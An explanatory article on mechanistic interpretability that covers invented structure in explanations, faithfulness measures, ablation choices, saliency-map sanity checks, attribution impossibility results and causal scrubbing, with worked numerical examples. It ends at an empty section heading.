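# How interpretability tools can invent structure a model does not have, and the constraints that limit it

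## What it means for an explanation to contain structure the model lacks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers divide a trained network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description against the network. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, and training sets the network's numerical values. Because nobody designed the parts, researchers have to work out where one ends and the next begins. The software tools they use for this can return an explanation that contains structure the model lacks, meaning that it reproduces the network's outputs through steps the network never carries out.

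*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. An explanation with invented steps can seem accurate on the inputs it was tested on and still fail to meet this definition.

### The parts of a language model

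A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that are learned in training and stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from one particular input. Each layer of the network takes in a list of activations, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. A neuron is one entry in such a list.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the stream after any layer as the starting vector plus everything the components up to that point have added.

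Those components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes how strongly each token should draw on the others, then adds the corresponding mixture to the stream. An MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. At the end, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

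Heads and neurons look like obvious parts for an explanation to use, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Researchers have therefore built tools that look for other parts, and the tools' outputs take different forms:

- An attribution method gives a ranking, with a score for how much each part or each piece of the input contributed.
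- Circuit discovery gives a subgraph: a small set of components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a dictionary, a large set of directions from which a few at a time add up to approximately the model's activation vector. A transcoder is a close relative that predicts a layer's output from its input, and so can stand in for the layer.
- Parameter decomposition gives a split of the weights into pieces, each a candidate mechanism.

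### Three kinds of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" when it fits the model, but they measure the fit in many ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight such measures and argues that the word leaves real choices open. This section distinguishes three meanings of "faithful".

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if running it in place of the model gives nearly the same outputs on the tested inputs.

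An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it computes its outputs by the same steps as the model, so that changing something in the explanation corresponds to changing something in the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the name "explanatory faithfulness" for a similar property, which requires the explanation's intermediate values at each layer to closely match the model's activations over some distribution of inputs.

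Parameter faithfulness concerns weights. The parts named by the explanation must add up to the model's actual weights.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still describe the wrong steps. For example, a depth counter and a tally check can both be used to test whether a string of round brackets is balanced. The depth counter reads from left to right, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. It answers yes if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. The tally check answers yes if the string begins with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one, and has equal numbers of each. The two procedures agree on all 62 strings of one to five brackets, and on 63 of the 64 strings of six. They disagree on `())(()`, which the tally check accepts and the depth counter rejects because the count falls to minus one at the third bracket.

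Suppose the model is a depth counter and a tool returns the tally check as its explanation. The explanation scores perfectly on short strings. But the model contains no test of the first bracket, so the tool invented that test. The explanation also lacks the model's running count, so a researcher who wants to know what happens when the count goes wrong has nothing in the explanation to adjust.

More testing would eventually expose the tally check, but it cannot settle every case. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a looped network of four noisy units with a simple chain whose outputs have exactly the same statistics at the moment of response. Setting the input and reading that output cannot tell the two apart, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

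An explanation therefore has to be checked against the model's internals, but it can match the internal values on ordinary inputs without matching the steps that produce them. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) points out that two sorting algorithms forced to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. He then constructs transcoders that predict a layer's output well but compute it differently from the layer itself. Matching the model layer by layer rules out some invented structure but not all of it, because different computations within a single layer can produce the same output.

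Another constraint is that the parts must sum to the model's weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that parts meeting this constraint must reproduce the model's behaviour when all of them are present, but parts that reproduce the behaviour need not sum to the weights, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. However, a correct sum does little to constrain the individual parts. A weight of 5 can be split into 2 + 3, 1 + 4, or 9 − 4, where the two parts partly cancel. The undivided model also meets the constraint, as a single part.

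Researchers also disagree about whether large networks have definite mechanisms for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that they do, and that researchers can be right or wrong about the internal structure a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations more pragmatically, as simplified models that answer a chosen set of questions about the network. Invented structure is a problem on either view, and on the pragmatic view it matters as soon as someone asks a question outside the chosen set.

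### Measuring the match and removing parts

To compare outputs, researchers often use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the model gives outcome *i* the probability P(i) and the explanation gives it Q(i), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i)),

summed over all outcomes. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. If a model splits its prediction evenly between "he" and "she", and the explanation gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 using natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37, so the order matters.

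Researchers measure how compact an explanation is by counting the parts active on an input, a number called L0. The list (0, 3, 0, 0.2) has an L0 of 2 because two of its entries are nonzero. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 working pieces, with an average L0 of 205 at each token. When L0 and KL divergence are both low, the explanation is short and reproduces the model's outputs accurately. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction of the outputs "necessary (though not sufficient)" for mechanistic faithfulness.

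Most tests of whether a part of a model matters rely on ablation, which means removing the part's contribution and observing the output. Later computations still require a value in its place, so every ablation is a replacement. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activation, and resampling ablation uses the part's activation on a different, randomly drawn input.

Consider a part whose activation is 4 on input A and 8 on input B, with both inputs equally common. The next step outputs the distance between that activation and 6, which is 2 in both cases. Here is what happens to the output on input A:

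| Ablation | Value put in | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Resampling, drawing B | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The part seems crucial, moderately important or irrelevant depending on the number that replaced it. The next step never receives 0 or 6 in normal use, and both values produce outputs that never normally occur. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that, in general, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. The example also shows why mean and resampling ablation differ. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling ablation averages the effects of many separate replacements.

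Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) observe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resampling ablation remove only the information in a component that varies across the chosen inputs, and keep whatever is constant. This is useful for isolating a narrow task, but it means that the choice of inputs partly determines what is removed.

### How invented structure gets in

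The replacement value used to test a component can introduce structure that the model lacks into an explanation. For example, an engineer who wants to know what an outdoor thermometer contributes to a heating system might disconnect it in July and feed in a constant reading of zero degrees. When the boiler starts, the engineer might conclude that the thermometer had been suppressing it all summer, when the cold reading itself triggered it.

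Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the loss of real information, which they call "deletion", from the insertion of misleading information, which they call "spoofing". They replace a component with the constant that does the least damage on average. Like the other replacements, this constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage under another method must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, their method did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the apparent importance under those methods came from the inserted values. Resampling was harmless in the table above,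 but here it typically did more damage than mean ablation. One likely reason is that an activation from another sentence carries that sentence's names.

A tool can also invent structure by searching through many candidates. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. Anyone who sees only that person's guesses may look for a method behind them. Similarly, an interpretability tool may search through thousands of directions or subgraphs and keep the one that fits best, even though that fit can be due to chance.

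*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper includes a small analogous experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. The experiment ran 300 film-review sentences through the network and checked many directions in its activations for a correlation with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the network had learned nothing about sentiment. About one in twenty unrelated comparisons passes that threshold by chance, and a standard correction for the number of comparisons fixes the problem in this simple case. The correction helps less when several incompatible explanations all fit well, and the paper argues that the chance of picking a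 spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the space searched.

A substitute network with spare capacity can also contain structure the model lacks, because it can memorise results that the model computes. Suppose a shop clerk replaces a till that adds up prices. Many customers buy the same three items, so the clerk memorises their total. Every receipt is correct, but the till has no stored total for those items. If the shop raises the price of one item, the till's total changes but the memorised one stays the same.

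Olah's toy transcoders devote a unit to an input that recurs in their training data, though the model has no such unit. Pressure for a low L0, the number of active units, encourages this because a single unit for the whole input replaces several that would otherwise be active. A researcher who ranked explanations by accuracy and brevity alone would therefore prefer a transcoder that memorises the input to one that computes the output as the model does.

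### Wrong predictions about inputs and edits

An explanation that contains structure the model lacks can mislead people who apply it to new cases. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with twenty types of bracket. They then simplified the vectors that control attention in the second layer, cutting them to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns that had appeared in training, the simplified version made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On unseen patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably from the original's. A researcher who had studied only the simplified version would have wrongly expected the original to fail on those patterns.

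A second simplification erred in the other direction. The researchers forced each token to put all its attention on a single other token, a sharper rule than the model's own. The simplified version matched the model well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, and then it slightly outperformed the original. For a safety assessment, this is probably the worse mistake, because it makes the model look more capable than it is.

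Two networks can produce the same output for every possible input and still respond differently to changes in their weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that each draw a picture of a skull by computing a colour for every pixel position, so the image shows the network's whole behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by ordinary gradient descent to copy that network's picture, and the two images look identical. Changing certain single weights in the bred network alters the skull in an orderly way, for instance by opening the mouth wider, whereas changing a weight in the trained copy distorts the picture.

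Both networks are tiny, and neither is an interpretability tool's account of the other. But if someone used the bred network to explain its copy, the explanation would match the copy's output at every pixel and still wrongly suggest that the copy has a weight that opens the mouth.

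## Attribution maps that do not depend on the model they explain, 2017 to 2024

An attribution method explains an image classifier by scoring the pixels of an input image. Researchers usually draw the scores as a picture, called a saliency map, in which the most important pixels stand out. By 2018 these maps were popular, and people often judged them by whether they looked sensible.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

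The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second.

The gradient can be zero for an input that contributes to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. Adding a second input gives F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + x₂/2. At (2, 1) the output is 1.5, of which x₁ contributes 1. But F is flat (saturated) in x₁ there, so the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

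Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages each gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the distance that input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ increases from 0 to 2. Its gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its score is 2 × ½ = 1. The score for x₂ is 1 × ½ = ½.

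The two scores add up to 1.5, which is exactly how much the output changed. This property is the completeness axiom:

Σ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. On each small step along the path, the change in F is the sum of each input's gradient times that input's change, and adding up all the steps gives the total change. The path does not have to be straight.

### Different paths, different scores

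Sundararajan and colleagues also consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and the division of credit depends on the route:

| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 1 | 0 |
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the last two routes | ½ | ½ |

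In the second row, raising x₁ has no effect while x₂ is still zero, so x₂ gets all the credit when it moves. Every route is monotone, meaning no input moves backwards, and every row adds up to 1. The last row is the Shapley value, which averages over *n*! routes, one for each order in which the *n* inputs could switch from baseline to actual value. A popular method called SHAP approximates it. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

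"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) proposed axioms to narrow the choice of attribution method. Besides completeness, it required that an input that never affects the output score zero (the dummy axiom), and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their scores (linearity). It also required that two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same scores (implementation invariance). Citing a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, it stated that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy all four axioms.

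That statement was wrong. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the cost-sharing theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody's share is negative, whereas a network's output can fall as well as rise. Attribution along a path that doubles back satisfies the axioms but lies outside the family the theorem describes. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if moving the inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output. For differentiable networks, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this new axiom are exactly the averages over monotone paths.

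The axioms allow a large family of methods, and the person running the analysis chooses the path and the baseline. The baseline can also hide features the network uses. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero because it matches the baseline, even if the network recognises a blackbird by its colour.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that implementation invariance requires attributions to ignore every aspect of how a network is implemented. Two networks that compute the same function by different steps must therefore get identical scores. This is reasonable for assigning credit to inputs, but the scores cannot reveal which steps the network used.

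### Randomising the network

If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a photograph classifier, and both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

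The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed however many layers of weights the researchers randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by GradCAM, also hardly changed. When the labels were random, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

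Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks of Inception, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. The rank correlation between the old and new scores stayed high when the researchers ignored the scores' signs, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had raised the issue of signs in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods...*, a reply to an earlier workshop version of the study.

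The bird stayed visible after randomisation because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With a black baseline, this multiplier is the photograph itself, so the map is the photograph multiplied by something else. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the multiplier and found that the similarity between maps from the original and randomised Inception networks fell by almost half. For a text classifier, the scores became dissimilar after randomisation with or without the multiplier. One reason is that each word's score is a sum over many dimensions, where positive and negative values cancel.

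### Disputes about how to measure similarity

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected the outcome of earlier tests comparing maps from trained and random networks. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight the digit. In one of the tasks they designed to avoid this problem, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to label only the first. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

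Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the similarity score itself. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated static, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as a good result in this test. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect mark. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps explain why they did so well.

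Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the top leaves much of a network intact. The lower layers still respond to the same shapes, and some architectures have skip connections that carry activations around a randomised layer. In ResNet-34, one such network, the scores for the 1,000 image classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar. They also found that blurring the regions ranked highest by guided backpropagation affected the prediction more than blurring those ranked highest by the gradient or integrated gradients.

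None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. Failures also need careful interpretation, since Yona and Greenfeld turned one into a pass by changing the task. Still, the original experiments showed that a map's convincing appearance is poor evidence that it reflects anything the network learned. Researchers have since also used randomised networks as a control for sparse dictionaries.

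### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than guessing on questions such as whether raising a loan applicant's credit score would help them.

An example with a single input, baseline 0 and actual value 1, shows why. Suppose model A outputs its input. Model B's output rises three times as fast, reaches 1.5 when the input is 0.5, and then falls steadily, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness forces the score to be 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in the input from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. A third model's output could rise and fall back to 0, giving a score of 0 even though the model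 is very sensitive to small changes. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because a feature whose effect simply adds to the others must get the score it would get alone.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and must choose between two possible behaviours of the model near the input. It assumes that:

- the input can vary continuously in the neighbourhood of interest, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside that neighbourhood;
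- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a simple piecewise-linear shape outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do.

Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the same chance when the second is true. Under these assumptions the two add up to at most 1, the total for a coin toss, whereas a perfect test would reach 2.

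Complexity is not really why a linear summary fails on model B, which has only two straight pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), in a comparison with its own impossibility result, objects that it is unsurprising for a linear summary to fail on highly complex functions, but model B is not one of them.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

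Extra knowledge can restore the inference. If the model is known to be linear, the attribution scores give its slopes. For a small enough change to a feature, the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to it. In the saturated example above, the zero gradient for x₁ was correct in this sense, because nudging x₁ from 2 would not change the output. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the feature and looking at the outputs.

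### Gradient attribution in circuit research

Researchers who study circuits run a similar experiment on the inside of a model. Activation patching is like resampling ablation, but takes the replacement from a chosen contrasting prompt. It needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate the change in the output with a gradient. If M is the output score, *a* the activation and *a*′ its replacement, then

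M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

This shortcut, called attribution patching, covers every component with a single backward pass. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, list automated circuit discovery, circuits of sparse features and large-scale circuit tracing (the source of attribution graphs) among its current uses. In parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues also used gradient attribution to choose which pieces of the weights were active on each input, because testing every combination of ablations would have been infeasible. They list better attributions among the next steps for their method.

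The estimate uses the gradient at a single point, so it also has the saturation problem. *AtP* (2024) reports many false negatives among attention heads' queries and keys, the vectors that determine how strongly one token draws on another. Attention uses a function called softmax, which flattens out when one token has nearly all the weight, so the gradient can be near zero even for a component that matters. Recomputing the softmax exactly and approximating only the later steps removed many of these errors.

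The estimate can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the true effect on average.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the curvature of the rest of the network, which responds nonlinearly to the change. Methods that correct only for the patched component's curvature miss this, because the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the component's. Adding a term for the whole network's curvature, in several steps from *a* to *a*′, cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors are often concentrated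 in a few components. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. By measuring a few components exactly and using their errors to adjust the rest, they reduced the error on single prompts by up to 26%.

These corrections bring the estimates closer to the effect of patching one component at a time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate single-component effects do not imply a faithful circuit. For example, if the output is the larger of two activations and both equal 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, so both components would score zero even if their individual effects were measured perfectly. Setting both to 0 lowers the output by 1.

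Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so it does not solve this problem. In their reply to the randomisation study, Sundararajan and Taly randomised a digit classifier layer by layer and printed the sum of the integrated-gradients scores beneath each map. At every stage, the sum approximated the difference between the network's output for the digit and its output for a black image. This held for the random network as well as the trained one, so a correct sum is no evidence that the scores describe how a network recognises a digit.

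## Causal scrubbing: testing a hypothesis by resampling everything it calls irrelevant, 2022

An attribution score for a component does not show what the component computes or how later components use the result. Researchers who study circuits propose explanations of both, but for a long time they checked each explanation with ad hoc tests. In December 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a general test. It relies on the fact that any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a component only detects whether a sentence is a question, its activation on one question should work as well as its activation on another. If a component is irrelevant to the task, its activation on any input should work. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once and measures how far the model's performance falls.

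### The parts of a hypothesis

A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation in which each node is a step and each arrow carries a result to a later step. A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of:

- G, a graph of the model's own computation, with nodes such as attention heads;
- I, a smaller graph of the researcher's interpretation, with nodes such as "are there as many opening brackets as closing ones?";
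- c, a map that assigns each node of I to a different node of G.

If one step feeds another in I, the map must match them to parts of the model that are connected by an arrow in G. Any part of the model that the map leaves out counts as irrelevant.

The interpretation only has to determine which inputs a component treats alike, so the researcher does not have to explain how the activations encode a value in I.

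### The algorithm

1. Draw a random reference input from the dataset.
2. Start at the model's output and list the parts of the model that feed directly into it.
3. For each of these parts that has a counterpart in I, draw a random new input on which the counterpart has the same value as it has on the reference input.
4. To get that part's activation, repeat from step 2, with the part in place of the output and the new input in place of the reference input. At the model's input layer, stop and use the current reference input itself.
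5. For the parts with no counterpart in I, draw one random input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
6. Run the model's own calculation on this mixture of activations, and compare the output with the correct answer for the original reference input.
7. Do this for many reference inputs and average the loss.

Each path through the interpretation gets its own inputs, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of I.

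Redwood Research chose resampling over zero and mean ablation because researchers who call a component irrelevant usually mean that it carries no information about the current input that helps with the task. They rarely mean that the model would work without the component. Resampling replaces the component's activation with its activation on a random other input, which keeps everything typical of the component and removes only its connection to the current input.

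### A worked example

Suppose a model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when they differ. It has two internal units, A and B. A is 1 if at least one input is 1, B is 1 if both are, and the output is A − B. The dataset contains each of the four possible inputs once.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
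| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The true hypothesis is that A represents "at least one input is 1" and B represents "both inputs are 1". If the reference input is (0, 1), the algorithm draws any input with at least one 1 for A, and A is 1 on all three such inputs. For B, it draws any input that does not have two 1s, and B is 0 on all three. The output is therefore always 1, which is correct. The swaps also leave the output correct for the other reference inputs.

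Now take a false hypothesis: A carries x₁, B carries x₂, and the last step checks whether they differ. This interpretation gives the right answer on all four inputs, so nobody could reject it by comparing its outputs with the model's. With (0, 1) as the reference, the algorithm draws an input with x₁ = 0 for A and one with x₂ = 1 for B. The four combinations are equally likely:

| Input drawn for A | Input drawn for B | A | B | Output |
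|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only one of the four outputs is correct. The squared errors are 1, 4, 0 and 1, which average 1.5. The average is 0.5 for each of the reference inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 0 for (1, 0), so the overall loss is 0.625.

### The score

Redwood Research reports results as a percentage of loss recovered:

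% loss recovered = 100 × (E_scrubbed − E_randomised) / (E_model − E_randomised)

E_model is the ordinary model's average loss, and E_scrubbed is its average loss after the swaps. E_randomised is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs so that they are no longer paired with the correct answers. In the example, E_model is 0 and E_randomised is 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Loss after swaps | Loss recovered |
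|---|---|---|
| A: at least one input is 1. B: both are 1 | 0 | 100% |
| A: at least one input is 1. B is irrelevant | 0.375 | 25% |
| A carries x₁. B carries x₂ | 0.625 | −25% |

The score is negative in the last row because the swaps do more damage than shuffling the outputs. One reason is that the swaps can make the model output −1, which it never does on its own.

### Testing a bracket classifier

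The researchers first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers of two attention heads each and classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. They began by testing a simplified version of an explanation from their earlier work. Under this hypothesis, two heads check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.

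This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. In the full account, the two counting heads also detect strings that begin with a closing bracket, such as `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but cannot be balanced. Adding this check to the hypothesis raised the recovered loss to 93%.

They then specified where the heads get their information. A hypothesis about the inputs to the counting heads scored 88%. Another, about how the depth head combines evidence from each position in the string, scored 77%, then 84% after they described an earlier head's attention more accurately. Tested together, all the claims scored 72%, with up to 51 different strings contributing to a single run. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, and errors in the description build up.

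These percentages look better than they should because the shuffled baseline has such a high loss, 4.30. The classifier is so confident that each wrong answer adds a lot to its loss. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a classifier that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, or a score of about 87% on the same scale. The combined hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high.

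A team member acknowledged in the online discussion that they should have included this comparison. He still thought the result was meaningful because the swaps leave the model's extreme confidence in place, and he expected the scrubbed model to do much better than the constant guess once its confidence was recalibrated.

### Testing induction heads

Language models are good at continuing text that repeats. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Durs", it can predict "ley". In the standard account, this takes two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in a later layer then attends to a token marked with the current one and copies that marked token as the prediction.

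A companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests this account on a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. It uses passages ending in tokens after which repetition often helps. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different passage. Each score below is the share of this gap that a hypothesis recovers.

| Hypothesis | Gap recovered |
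|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Induction heads also use the average effect of other first-layer heads | 62% |
| They also match on up to three recent tokens | 76% |
| As above, but with four first-layer heads exempt from the swaps | 91% |
| Three of those heads instead act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| The previous-token head also behaves differently near some words and punctuation | 89% |

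The researchers also tested each part of the standard account separately. The claim about what the induction heads copy scored 90%, the claim about the marks they search among scored 79%, and the claim about what they search for scored only 51%. The last score was low partly because the heads use more than the current token to search for a match.

### What a passing score establishes

A score of 100% means that the swaps the hypothesis permits leave the model's average loss on the chosen dataset unchanged, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis itself. The test depends only on which inputs the interpretation groups together, so a researcher who described unit B in the worked example as detecting "not both inputs are 1" would get the same swaps and the same score. The test also uses only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, whereas causal abstraction, a related framework, includes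 swaps that should change it.

A vague hypothesis can pass because it permits few swaps. One hypothesis about the bracket classifier is that its output represents whether the string is balanced. This allows swaps only between strings that are both balanced or both unbalanced. Since the model is almost always right, the hypothesis scores 100% without explaining how the model works. Similarly, in the induction experiments, exempting four heads from the swaps gave the highest score, but the researchers considered that hypothesis too vague and looked for a more specific one.

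The rules also let researchers rewrite the model's graph, as long as the new graph gives the same output for every input. This is useful for splitting a sum into its terms, but the team noted that researchers could also replace the model with a lookup table. A hypothesis about the table might then pass, even though the model has no table. Researchers who make a claim about the model's own steps therefore need to justify the rewrite separately.

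### Errors that cancel

Some false hypotheses score well because the swaps reduce the model's error. Suppose the model's output includes a random error, and a researcher writes that error as two equal halves. In the original model, both halves come from the same input and add up to the full error. If the hypothesis lets them come from different inputs, they partly cancel, and the variance of their sum is half as large. The scrubbed model then performs better than it should, which can make up for a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis.

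Something similar happened with the bracket classifier when the researchers split the depth head's input into separate terms and drew each from its own string. The score rose from 77% to 84%, although the hypothesis had become more specific. They concluded that the swaps had weakened misleading signals and that the improvement was not legitimate.

A model may also contain a component that suppresses a rule of thumb in cases where the rule would fail. On data where the rule works, this component only hurts performance. Leaving it out of the hypothesis makes the rule look more effective than it is, and this overestimate can hide the fact that the hypothesis is missing other parts.

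Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. But the team had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that rewrite the model's graph in incompatible ways.

### Loss and the function behind it

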